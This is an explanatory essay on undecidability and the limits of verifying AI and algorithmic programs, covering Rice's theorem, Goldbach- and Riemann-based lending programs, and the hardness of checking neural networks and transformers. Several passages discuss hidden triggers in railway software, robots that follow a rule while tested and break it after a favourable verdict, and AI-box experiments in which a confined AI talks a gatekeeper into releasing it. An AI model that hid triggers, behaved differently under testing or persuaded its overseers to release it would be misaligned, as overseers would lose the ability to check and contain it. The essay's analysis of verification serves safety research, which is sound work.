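Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines which rules allow a procedure to confirm at least every violation or every case of compliance. The example is a gatekeeper who must judge programs written by an AI assistant. If a program must never open a safe, search can confirm every violation, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. If a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

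The rule about memos has the same form as attribute independence, with the memo in place of the group. Suppose a lending program approves members of group A immediately, but for members of group B it first runs Q on *w* and then approves. If Q never halts, applicants from group B wait forever for a decision. Nobody can confirm this by waiting, because a program that never halts looks the same as a slow one.

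The table applies these results to lending programs with unlimited incomes.

| Rule | Can a search find every violation? | Can any procedure confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve an income below 20 | Yes | No |
| Group never changes the decision, for programs that always answer | Yes | No |
| Group never changes the decision, for programs that may run forever | No | No |
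| Every applicant eventually gets an answer | No | No |

Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every feasible test. Certifying it would require a proof of the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

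### The guard and the railway software

Undecidability can also affect a machine's own moral choices, if the right choice depends on what another program will do. Englert and colleagues construct such a case from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about a runaway trolley and a switch. They first present three cases in which even a person could fail to do the right thing, for more familiar reasons.

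1. A trolley is heading for a group of children. You can divert it to another track, where it would severely injure some workmen. Neither choice is simply right.
2. The switch is set towards an empty track, but a notorious villain stands ready to turn it towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting. Unknown to you, she is just now renouncing evil and would let the trolley pass. A right choice exists, but it depends on a decision that she is free to make either way.
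3. The villain is plainly pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. Shooting her would do harm for nothing. The facts are settled this time, but you lack one of them.
4. An automatic control is about to replace the lever. Its engineer is the villain, who claims to have repented. She delivers the unit in person and provides free access to its source code.

In the fourth case, the software might be harmless, or a certain date or sequence of signals might make it direct a train onto a track where people are working. A guard detains the engineer while checking the code. The guard must eventually release her and let her install the software if no input makes it do this, and must keep her in custody otherwise. So exactly one choice is right, the guard has all the information that determines it, and nothing depends on chance or free will.

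Englert and colleagues prove that a computer-controlled robot in the guard's place can't always choose correctly. They make no claim about a human guard. They then show that the result holds even if the engineer promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the length of the input.

This promise rules out infinite loops, so the robot can run the software on any particular input and get the result within a known time. But the robot has to determine whether any input triggers the fatal instruction, and there are infinitely many inputs to check.

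Their Proposition 10 states this precisely. Suppose a program *A* stops within *c* × *n* + *c* steps on every input of *n* bits, where *c* is a whole number. No algorithm can always decide, given *A*, *c* and one of *A*'s instructions, whether *A* executes that instruction on some input.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Given any program *B* and input *y*, build *A* as follows:

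1. *A* stores *y* as a constant and accepts any string of bits as its input.
2. If the input has *n* bits, *A* simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. If *B* halts within those steps, *A* jumps to instruction *i* and stops there.
4. Otherwise *A* stops at a different instruction.

With an efficient step counter, the simulation takes at most *c* × *n* + *c* steps for some *c*, so the promise of linear time is true. If *B* halts on *y* after 1,000 steps, *A* reaches *i* on every input of 1,000 bits or more, and reaches the other instruction on shorter inputs. If *B* never halts on *y*, *A* never reaches *i*. An algorithm that could always tell whether some input reaches *i* would therefore solve the halting problem. The lending program that runs Q for a number of steps set by the income works the same way.

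The robot could hold the engineer while it tries one input after another. It would then treat every malicious engineer correctly but never release an innocent one. Englert and colleagues deliberately set no time limit on the detention, so the robot doesn't fail for lack of time.

Real software has contained dormant instructions of this kind. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, which revealed itself on a specific date, and the German authorities' surveillance software, which contained code that would have been unconstitutional to use. They also apply the dilemma to military drones that inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious.

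Undecidability is a worst-case result. It means that every algorithm for deciding a property fails on some programs, which might be rare and contrived. It is also hard to say whether an algorithm succeeds on "most" programs, because the proportion depends on how programs are encoded as strings. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which include 2.2 million random programs, suggest that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This offers little reassurance to anyone who suspects that an adversary wrote the software they are checking.

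The dilemma also arises only because the engineer's freedom depends on a verdict on her code. A real railway could reject any software it can't verify and still let her go home. Its verifier would then be sound but incomplete. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar approach for intelligent machines, in which producers supply proofs that a computer can check.

### Programs that might harm people

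Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same kind of reduction to the question of whether a program will harm humans. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D harms humans, and a controller that lets R run only if the answer is no. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that runs a program T on an input I and then runs a procedure that harms humans. T runs in isolation, so it can't do any harm itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.

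The argument so far is Rice's theorem applied to one more property. The paper's title makes a bolder claim, about a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. To support it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also argue that formal verification can't help, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted that way.

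The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputes this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It argues that engineers could design an AI system not to execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the procedures they choose to carry out.

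This objection seems right. The theorem concerns a checker that must judge every program, and a machine that can run any program won't necessarily do so. The objection is weaker for a system that runs whatever code strangers send it, since its designers don't choose those programs.

### Robots that keep running

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute, and perhaps produce an output. It doesn't directly cover robots, which keep sensing and acting and have to respond to each new situation within a limited time. The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann have extended the theorem to such machines.

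Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots*, start with a robot that always acts ethically. They modify it to run the next 100 steps of some other computation in each cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and to switch to actions that are not always ethical if that computation halts. The modified robot always acts ethically exactly when the computation never halts. No algorithm can decide, for every computation, whether it halts, so none can decide, for every robot, whether its actions will always be ethical. The proof assumes that the robot has potentially unlimited memory, since the added computation may need it. It also assumes that programmers can combine programs in this way, and that replacing an ethical robot's actions can make it unethical.

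Their main theorem drops the assumption of unlimited memory. It concerns a module that judges a single interaction, such as whether the message one robot is about to send another is ethical. A robot can consult the module about its own next message and then do the opposite, just as Contrary does with Halts. The theorem covers any deterministic module, "algorithmic or otherwise", so it would also apply to a panel of people who always give the same answer to the same question.

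It needs several assumptions, though:

- Robots can read the programs and current states of the robots they target.
- In some situations, both an ethical and an unethical message are available.
- The module always answers yes or no, and never "I don't know".
- The module is efficient enough for a robot to use (unless robots have no memory limit).

The argument also requires that the robot be able to consult the module. If the module is an algorithm, some possible robot program contains a copy of it. But if the module is a panel of people, they could refuse to answer the robot, and the argument would then fail.

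Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, give a version closer to Rice's theorem. They describe a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of situations and responses, and consider whether a robot that always idles would satisfy a given rule. If it would, as with "never injure anyone", they build a robot that idles while it simulates a computation and starts breaking the rule if the computation halts. If it would not, as with "keep answering emergency calls", their robot obeys the rule until the computation halts and then idles forever. In both cases, a procedure that correctly judged every robot would solve the halting problem.

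This proof requires that each cycle take a bounded number of instructions, and that the robot either have a universal processor or be able to pass the simulation to an outside computer. The rule must also be what the paper calls regular, which means that behaviour that breaks the rule must still break it after an initial period of idling, and a robot that breaks the rule by idling forever must still break it if it was active first. "Never injure anyone" is regular, but "stay still for the first ten cycles" is not, because a robot that breaks it by moving immediately would comply if it first idled for ten cycles.

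Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider verifiers that may read the program and put the robot through a test of their choice before giving a verdict. Their robot follows the rule during the test, then starts to break it if the verdict is "yes" and continues to follow it if the verdict is "no". This rules out every such verifier, algorithmic or not, but only if the robot can learn the verdict. The proof therefore does not cover an examiner who is not an algorithm and keeps the verdict secret. It also requires consistency, meaning that a verifier which answers "no" after one test of a robot would answer "no" after any other, a requirement Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit is "quite strong".

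### What "undecidable" means for a single program

An undecidable question can still have an easy answer for a particular program. CSER's response to Alfonseca and colleagues' paper gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. CSER wrote the response partly because popular summaries had presented the paper as showing that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences, which confuses "undecidable" with "unknowable for this program". The paper itself explains that the halting theorem rules out predicting every program but still allows predictions about some.

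Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct verdict on every program, but it does not rule out a proof about one program. For example, the proof that religion never affects the German wage tax covers every possible input. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) blurs this distinction when it says that, by Rice's theorem, the guarantees of automated content moderation, code review and the verification of aligned AI "can never be total".

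Englert and colleagues worried that governments might exploit the same confusion. If an autonomous weapon violated the laws of war, the responsible government could call the violation an unfortunate but provably unavoidable exception. The theorem doesn't support that excuse, because it rules out only a checker that works for all programs. The makers of a particular weapon choose its program, and they could have chosen one they were able to verify.

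## Which programs can still be proved ethical, and which true statements have no proof

Rice's theorem applies when a property depends only on a program's outputs, some programs have the property while others lack it, and the checker has to handle every program. If one of these conditions fails, a checker that is always right may or may not exist.

### Properties that involve more than the outputs

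Two programs can give the same outputs even though one answers in a microsecond and the other takes a year. Fox argues that the qualities people want in intelligent machines often depend on such differences, so Rice's theorem would not apply to those qualities.

Fox calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever one program has it, every program that computes the same function has it too, and syntactic otherwise. "The group never changes the decision" is semantic, while "the code never reads the group" is syntactic, because a program that reads the group can make the same decisions as one that doesn't.

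If two programs compute the same function, they either both have a given semantic trait or both lack it, so a semantic trait is a property of the function. By Rice's theorem, every semantic trait is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

The converse is false, because some syntactic traits are undecidable. Many are decidable, such as whether the word "group" occurs in the code. An undecidable one is "the group never changes the decision, and the code has an even number of characters". This trait is syntactic because adding a blank at the end of the code removes it without changing any decision. If a checker for it existed, we could test whether any program is fair by adding a blank if the program has an odd number of characters and then running the checker. No checker can decide fairness for every program, so the trait is undecidable.

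(Fox's own example is the trait of having *n* internal states and halting on every input. The proof assumes that a single algorithm handles every *n*. For one fixed *n* and a fixed set of symbols, only finitely many machines exist, so a finite table of answers would decide the trait.)

Fox also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. Suppose a regulator accepts every program in which group never changes the decision, and exempts three old programs that discriminate. This trait is syntactic, since a rewritten version of an exempt program would not be exempt. But a checker for the trait, together with the list of three exemptions, would decide fairness for all programs, which no checker can do. Fox's Theorem 8 generalises this to any trait that consists of a nonempty semantic part and a finite, nonzero number of further programs.

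### Adding a time limit

Fox applies these results to morality. In one example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, and colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people. If the program deliberates too long, the bus goes over the edge. Fox concludes that a machine that is almost always too slow to act cannot count as moral, and conjectures that being moral includes a time limit.

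Any trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, provided some program has it, because a programmer can always add useless loops that slow that program beyond the limit without changing its outputs. So if the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm could recognise moral machines.

Fox makes a similar objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, who treated containment as a matter of outputs. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Anyone able to read the memory could learn the secret, although the program computes the same function as one that never writes it down. If containment covers what a program writes to memory, it is syntactic, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable.

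Fox is right about the scope of Rice's theorem, but this is a weak reason for optimism. A reduction from the halting problem can also show that a syntactic trait is undecidable, as long as the computation it adds does not itself break the rule being checked. Englert and colleagues did this for a time limit by having the railway software simulate only as many steps as the limit allows. Suppose every program declares a constant *c* in its first line. Fox's result then implies that the trait "stops within *c* × *n* + *c* steps on every input of *n* bits, and never directs a train onto an occupied track" is syntactic, and the result of Englert and colleagues implies that it is undecidable.

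Theorem 8, which Fox suggests might one day show that morality is undecidable, does not apply to traits with a time limit. The theorem requires a trait to have a semantic part, meaning some programs whose equivalents all have the trait. A trait with a time limit has no semantic part, because every program has equivalents that are too slow.

Fox nevertheless suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of role-playing experiments from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and, using only a chat interface, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. This is evidence that containment can fail, but it has little bearing on whether an algorithm could predict which machines will escape.

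A time limit makes a trait decidable if it also limits the inputs that matter. The bus, for example, has a fixed deadline. A program that must answer within *k* steps can read at most *k* symbols, so a checker can run it on every input of up to *k* symbols and examine each answer, provided there is a computable test of whether an answer is acceptable. For the railway software, the permitted time grows with the length of the input, so no finite set of runs covers every case.

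### A ladder of program classes

Another way to avoid the limits of Rice's theorem is to restrict the class of programs. The table shows for which classes an algorithm can decide whether any input makes a program violate a rule about its outputs. The rule may use only the kind of arithmetic that the programs use.

| Class of programs | Is "no input causes a violation" decidable? |
|---|---|
| Finitely many inputs, always halting | Yes |
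| No loops, linear arithmetic on real numbers | Yes |
| No loops, polynomial arithmetic on real numbers | Yes |
| No loops, polynomials and exponentials on real numbers | Unknown |
| No loops, polynomial arithmetic on unlimited whole numbers | No |
| Loops and unlimited whole numbers | No, even if every program halts |

Linear arithmetic allows addition, comparison, and multiplication by constants. Here is an example:

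```
input: income, debt (real numbers, neither negative)
if income - 2 * debt >= 10 then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

Suppose the rule is never to approve anyone whose debt exceeds their income. A violation would need both income − 2 × debt ≥ 10 and debt > income. Together these give debt > 10 + 2 × debt, so debt would have to be below −10. The program doesn't accept such values, which proves that it follows the rule for infinitely many inputs.

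An algorithm can do the same for any program of this kind. A program without loops has finitely many paths, and each path that could lead to a violation gives a finite list of linear inequalities. The algorithm eliminates the variables one at a time until only numbers remain. If every list ends in a false statement such as "0 > 10", there is no violation.

Many neural networks belong to this class. Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs, applies an activation function to each, and passes the results to the next layer. The most common simple activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which a programmer could write as an if-statement. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that an algorithm can decide many specifications for ReLU networks, though probably not in polynomial time.

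Polynomial arithmetic also allows a program to multiply inputs by each other, such as a loan by an interest rate. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether statements about real numbers that use polynomials are true. It replaces a statement about an unknown number with an equivalent one that doesn't mention that number. For example, "some real *x* satisfies *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is equivalent to *b*² ≥ 4*c*. Tarski showed that such a replacement always exists, however many variables and inequalities the statement contains. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exactly verifying networks with nonlinear polynomial activation functions is as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

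Whether the same programs obey the rule becomes undecidable if their inputs can be whole numbers of any size. A program without loops can evaluate a polynomial and violate the rule if the result is zero. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether it equals zero for some whole-number inputs. Real numbers are easier because they have fewer gaps. For example, *x*² = 2 has a real solution but no whole-number one.

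### Networks with exponentials

Some neural networks use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A number *y* is the sigmoid of *x* exactly when *y* × (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) = 1. A claim about such a network is therefore a claim about real numbers that involves both polynomials and exponentials. Tarski's exponential function problem is whether an algorithm can decide all such claims.

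*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying neural networks that use ReLU, the sigmoid and a few related functions is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentials is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable is an old question in logic.

The lecture notes, from April 2026, give the status of Tarski's problem as unknown, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as a conjecture in September. However, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reached the same result in a new way. Schanuel's conjecture, which most specialists believe, concerns which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and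 their exponentials.

This gap in knowledge matters less for real networks than it may seem. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters. For deeper networks, it recommends allowing a small error. Suppose a network's risk score must never exceed 0.3, and the permitted error is 0.001. A checker can either confirm that the score never exceeds 0.3 or report that it gets above 0.299 for some input. This checker is sound, but it may reject a network that complies by less than 0.001. A network on an actual computer also uses numbers with a fixed number of digits, so it has finitely many inputs and belongs at the top of the table.

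Loops remove these advantages. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that a network only four neurons wide is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation, when it runs repeatedly on its own output. The halting problem therefore applies to it.

This problem does not arise for a particular machine whose memory has a fixed, finite size. But Gumbau Mezquita points out that certifying a system for every possible finite hardware size is again impossible in general. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures.

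### Building AI from parts that halt

The remaining premise of Rice's theorem is that some programs lack the property. A designer can make this false by working in a restricted framework where every program has it. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI this way, starting from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that all have the property, so nobody has to test whether an arbitrary system has it.

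The main concern is whether a program halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If the inputs have *L* bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^*L* of them and pass each input and output to a judge function, a program that determines whether the output is acceptable. This makes alignment decidable, though the number of runs quickly becomes impractical as *L* grows.

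A design that takes less work puts the judge function inside the system. Whenever the network produces an output that the judge rejects, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. If a lender's rule is "never approve an income below 20", the system would turn any such approval into a rejection. The complete system satisfies the rule whatever the network does, so nobody has to analyse the network.

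This works well for rules about a single run. Attribute independence compares two runs, but a different wrapper can enforce it by setting the group to A in every application before passing it to a deterministic program. Group parity is harder to enforce because a filter that checks each decision separately can't measure approval rates, although it could equalise them by rejecting everybody.

Loops are also a problem for this proposal. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so operators stop it after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent runs such a model in an outer loop, which might also never end. Some reasoning models even have their end markers replaced with the word "Wait" so that they continue for longer.

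Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole system, or an internal parameter that forces it into a final state after a certain number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward, until continuing can never be worthwhile. The counter is much safer because it stops the system whatever the model computes. The penalty works only if the system maximises that reward, which would itself have to be proved.

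They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true when the inputs have a fixed length, as in their neural network example, but false in general. The railway software constructed by Englert and colleagues always halts, and quickly, yet no algorithm can always determine whether some input triggers the fatal instruction. A counter that limits the number of steps would solve this problem too, but only if the limit is fixed rather than growing with the input, because a system that stops after a million steps can read only a limited amount of input.

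Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may have an unwelcome answer, since a system that always halts can still be harmful. Someone could also use the same kind of filter to replace good outputs with bad ones. The proposal also assumes that a judge function is available. For a minimum income, this function is a one-line comparison, but nobody knows how to write a judge function for human values.

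### From undecidable questions to unprovable statements

Undecidability concerns a class of programs. For a single program, the question "does it ever discriminate?" has one right answer, so either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. However, a given formal system may contain no proof that a particular program never discriminates, even when this is true.

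Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system cannot prove some true statements if it can express enough arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. A similar result for statements about programs follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. If some sound system could prove every true statement of the form "in this program, group never changes the decision", a regulator could determine whether any lending program discriminates, provided that the program always answers and accepts every whole number as an income. The regulator would alternate between two searches, trying the next income for both groups and checking whether the next text in a list of all possible texts is a valid proof that the program never discriminates. If the program discriminates, the first search finds an income that shows it, and soundness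 ensures that the second finds no proof. If it doesn't, the second search finds a proof. This method would work even for programs that discriminate if and only if some other program halts. That would solve the halting problem, so no such formal system exists.

For every sound formal system with machine-checkable proofs, there is a program that never discriminates, but the system cannot prove that it never does. Adding that fact as an axiom solves the problem for that one program. But the enlarged system is also sound, so the same argument produces another program that never discriminates, and the enlarged system cannot prove that either.

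Among programs that always answer, only compliant ones can lack a proof of their status, because two runs are enough to prove that a program discriminates. So if somebody showed that a system strong enough to check individual runs can't prove that such a program discriminates, the program would have to be compliant.

The argument also explains why the decidable classes have no such gaps. If an algorithm decides compliance for a class of programs, a record of its steps can serve as a proof, so every compliant program in the class has one. Conversely, suppose the programs in a class always answer and take whole numbers or texts as inputs. If a sound system proves compliance for every compliant program in the class, the two searches decide compliance for the class.

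### A program that looks for a contradiction in set theory

The argument shows that unprovable cases exist without giving an example. To construct one, take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics. A formal system is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. Number all possible texts, with the shortest first, and write this program:

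```
input: income (any whole number from 0 up), group
check as many texts as the income, starting from the first
if one of them is a ZFC proof of "0 = 1" and group = B
    then output "reject"
else if income >= 40 then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

Checking a proof is mechanical, so the program always returns a decision. If ZFC is consistent, the program never discriminates. If ZFC contains a contradiction, the program finds it once the income is large enough, and then rejects members of group B where it would approve members of group A with the same income.

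Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, this program treats both groups alike for every income, and ZFC cannot prove it. (If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including the false one that the program is fair.)

A system stronger than ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent. For example, mathematicians sometimes add an axiom that certain extremely large sets exist. The resulting proof wouldn't persuade anyone who doubts ZFC, since the stronger system is consistent only if ZFC is.

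The example should not worry a regulator much in practice. Mathematicians have worked with these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, and an honest lender has no reason to include such a search. The unprovable statement concerns all whole numbers, but if the program set a maximum income, running it on every permitted input would in principle answer the question.

Some of the best proof checkers also depend on trust in set theory. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes two checkers with a mathematical guarantee that no invalid proof will get past them, but that guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. An auditor who relies on it therefore has the same grounds for considering the program harmless.

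### A program that depends on the Riemann hypothesis

A program can also look just as hard to certify and later turn out to have a proof. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let D(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let H(*n*) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n* from 1 upwards,

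D(*n*) ≤ H(*n*) + *e*^H(*n*) × ln H(*n*).

For *n* = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so D(12) = 28. H(12) is about 3.103, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds, but only just. Here is a lending program that uses it:

```
input: income (any whole number from 0 up), group
if some n from 2 to the income breaks the inequality and group = B
    then output "reject"
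else if income >= 40 then output "approve"
else output "reject"
```

The program would discriminate only if the Riemann hypothesis were false. In that case some *n* would break the inequality, and the program would discriminate at every income from that *n* on (or from 40, if that is higher). Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, or whether a proof had yet to be found or did not exist in the usual formal systems.

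Alpöge settled the question with a proof that he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and announced on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released no conventional paper, only 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, after several independent checkers had accepted it and two comparison tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the accepted statement of the hypothesis.

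The lending program's fairness for every possible income became provable that day, although the program itself did not change. A complete formal proof would combine the Riemann hypothesis with Lagarias's theorem and a proof that the code evaluates the inequality correctly. The proof about the code must account for rounding, because when the two sides of the inequality are as close as they are for *n* = 12, a rounding error could make the program reject someone from group B even though the hypothesis is true.

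## When checking is possible in principle but too costly

Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle an algorithm can work out what any program on it will do. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If a program that receives no further input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A program that hasn't halted after 2ⁿ steps must have repeated a state, so a checker can find out whether it ever halts by running it for that many steps.

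Being able to check every case in principle helps very little in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible inputs grows in the same way. If a lender's form has 20 fields with 10 possible values each, it can be filled in 10²⁰ ways. Trying them all at a billion checks a second would take about 3,200 years. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

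Programs that read text have even more possible inputs. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier with only black-box access, meaning it can run a model but not read it, must in the worst case try every permitted input.

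A verifier that can read the program may be able to cover many inputs at once, as the structural proof did for the small lending program. But nobody knows how to verify neural networks efficiently in every case, even with full access to the weights.

### A logic puzzle inside a neural network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that networks of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, are hard to verify. They did this by encoding 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, in such a network.

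The puzzle has a number of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Each condition has three parts, and at least one of them must be true. The task is to determine whether some choice of values meets all the conditions at once. To translate the puzzle into a network, write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and proceed as follows:

1. For "not *c*", calculate 1 − *c*.
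2. For each condition, add up its three parts and calculate 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).
3. Add the results for all *m* conditions.

If all three parts of a condition are false, the sum is 0 and the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one part is true, the result is 1. For example, if all three are true, the sum is 3 and the result is 1 − ReLU(−2) = 1. The network therefore outputs *m* exactly when its input solves the puzzle. If the specification forbids the output *m*, any input that violates it solves the puzzle, so proving that the network complies also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

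A network can usually take any real number as an input, so a variable could be set to 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a part meant to exclude such values, but as printed it allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. One condition that works is ReLU(0.5 − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, which is true only if *x* is 0 or 1.

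Deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network give a forbidden output is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. The proof of hardness uses 3-SAT, which is also NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Because 3-SAT translates into the network problem in polynomial time, a polynomial-time algorithm for the network problem would give one for every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier can handle all such networks in polynomial time.

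The same construction can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's form consists of yes-or-no questions plus the applicant's group, written as 0 or 1. Let *y* be the puzzle network's output, and add a final unit that calculates ReLU(*y* − *m* + group). The lender approves an applicant if the result is 1. For group 0, the result is always 0 because *y* is never more than *m*. For group 1, the result is 1 if the applicant's answers solve the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The network therefore violates attribute independence exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

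### Counting the on-off patterns

The problem is hard because the units can be on or off in so many combinations. For any fixed combination, each unit that is on outputs its sum and the others output zero, which leaves a list of linear inequalities. Algorithms can find a solution to such a list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange used this fact to fix another gap in the original proof. A problem in NP needs short evidence for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input as that evidence, but they didn't show that it could be written with few enough digits. The on-off pattern is short because it has one bit per unit, and a checker can solve the corresponding inequalities.

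But 100 units allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion patterns a second would need about 40 trillion years. Ten units allow at most 1,024 patterns, however many inputs the network has. More generally, Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

Many patterns can never occur when a network has few inputs. With one input and one layer of 100 units, each unit switches at most once as the input rises, so there are at most 101 patterns. With 20 inputs, the maximum is about 7 × 10²⁰, which is much less than 2¹⁰⁰ but still too many to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, essentially no method scales better with the number of inputs than checking the cases by brute force.

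Making the network simpler in other ways doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value. *Parameterized Hardness* shows that small weights and few connections per unit don't remove the hardness either.

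A single run is enough to demonstrate a violation, but nobody knows a comparably short kind of evidence that works for every compliant network, so a proof of compliance may have to deal with a huge number of patterns. (Group parity requires counting or weighing the approved inputs, which is generally harder than finding one.)

### Transformers and texts of unlimited length

Most language models are transformers, which process a text through layers of attention. At each position in the text, an attention layer gives a score to the other positions and combines the information stored there, with weights that depend on the scores. Theorists study three versions:

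- Softmax attention makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so every position has some influence. Practical language models use this version.
- Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.
- Unique-hard attention picks just one of those positions, either the leftmost or the rightmost.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) considers encoders that read a whole text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. The problem is to determine whether an encoder accepts any text at all. Many verification tasks have this form. For example, if a filter must never let through a message with a certain phrase, verifying this means checking whether the filter accepts any text that contains the phrase.

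They prove that the problem is undecidable for an idealised encoder with average-hard attention. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which has a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. No algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles and rules, whether some finite triangle can be tiled from a given first tile to a given last one. The encoder treats a text as a tiled triangle, with one token for the first row, two for the second, and so on. Two layers compute each token's row and column from its position, and further attention compares each tile with its neighbours in the same row and the next one. The encoder accepts a text only if every rule holds, so it accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

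The problem is still undecidable with logarithmic precision, where the number of digits the encoder can use grows logarithmically with the length of the text. The proof only needs the encoder to keep track of rows, columns and positions, which fit within that limit.

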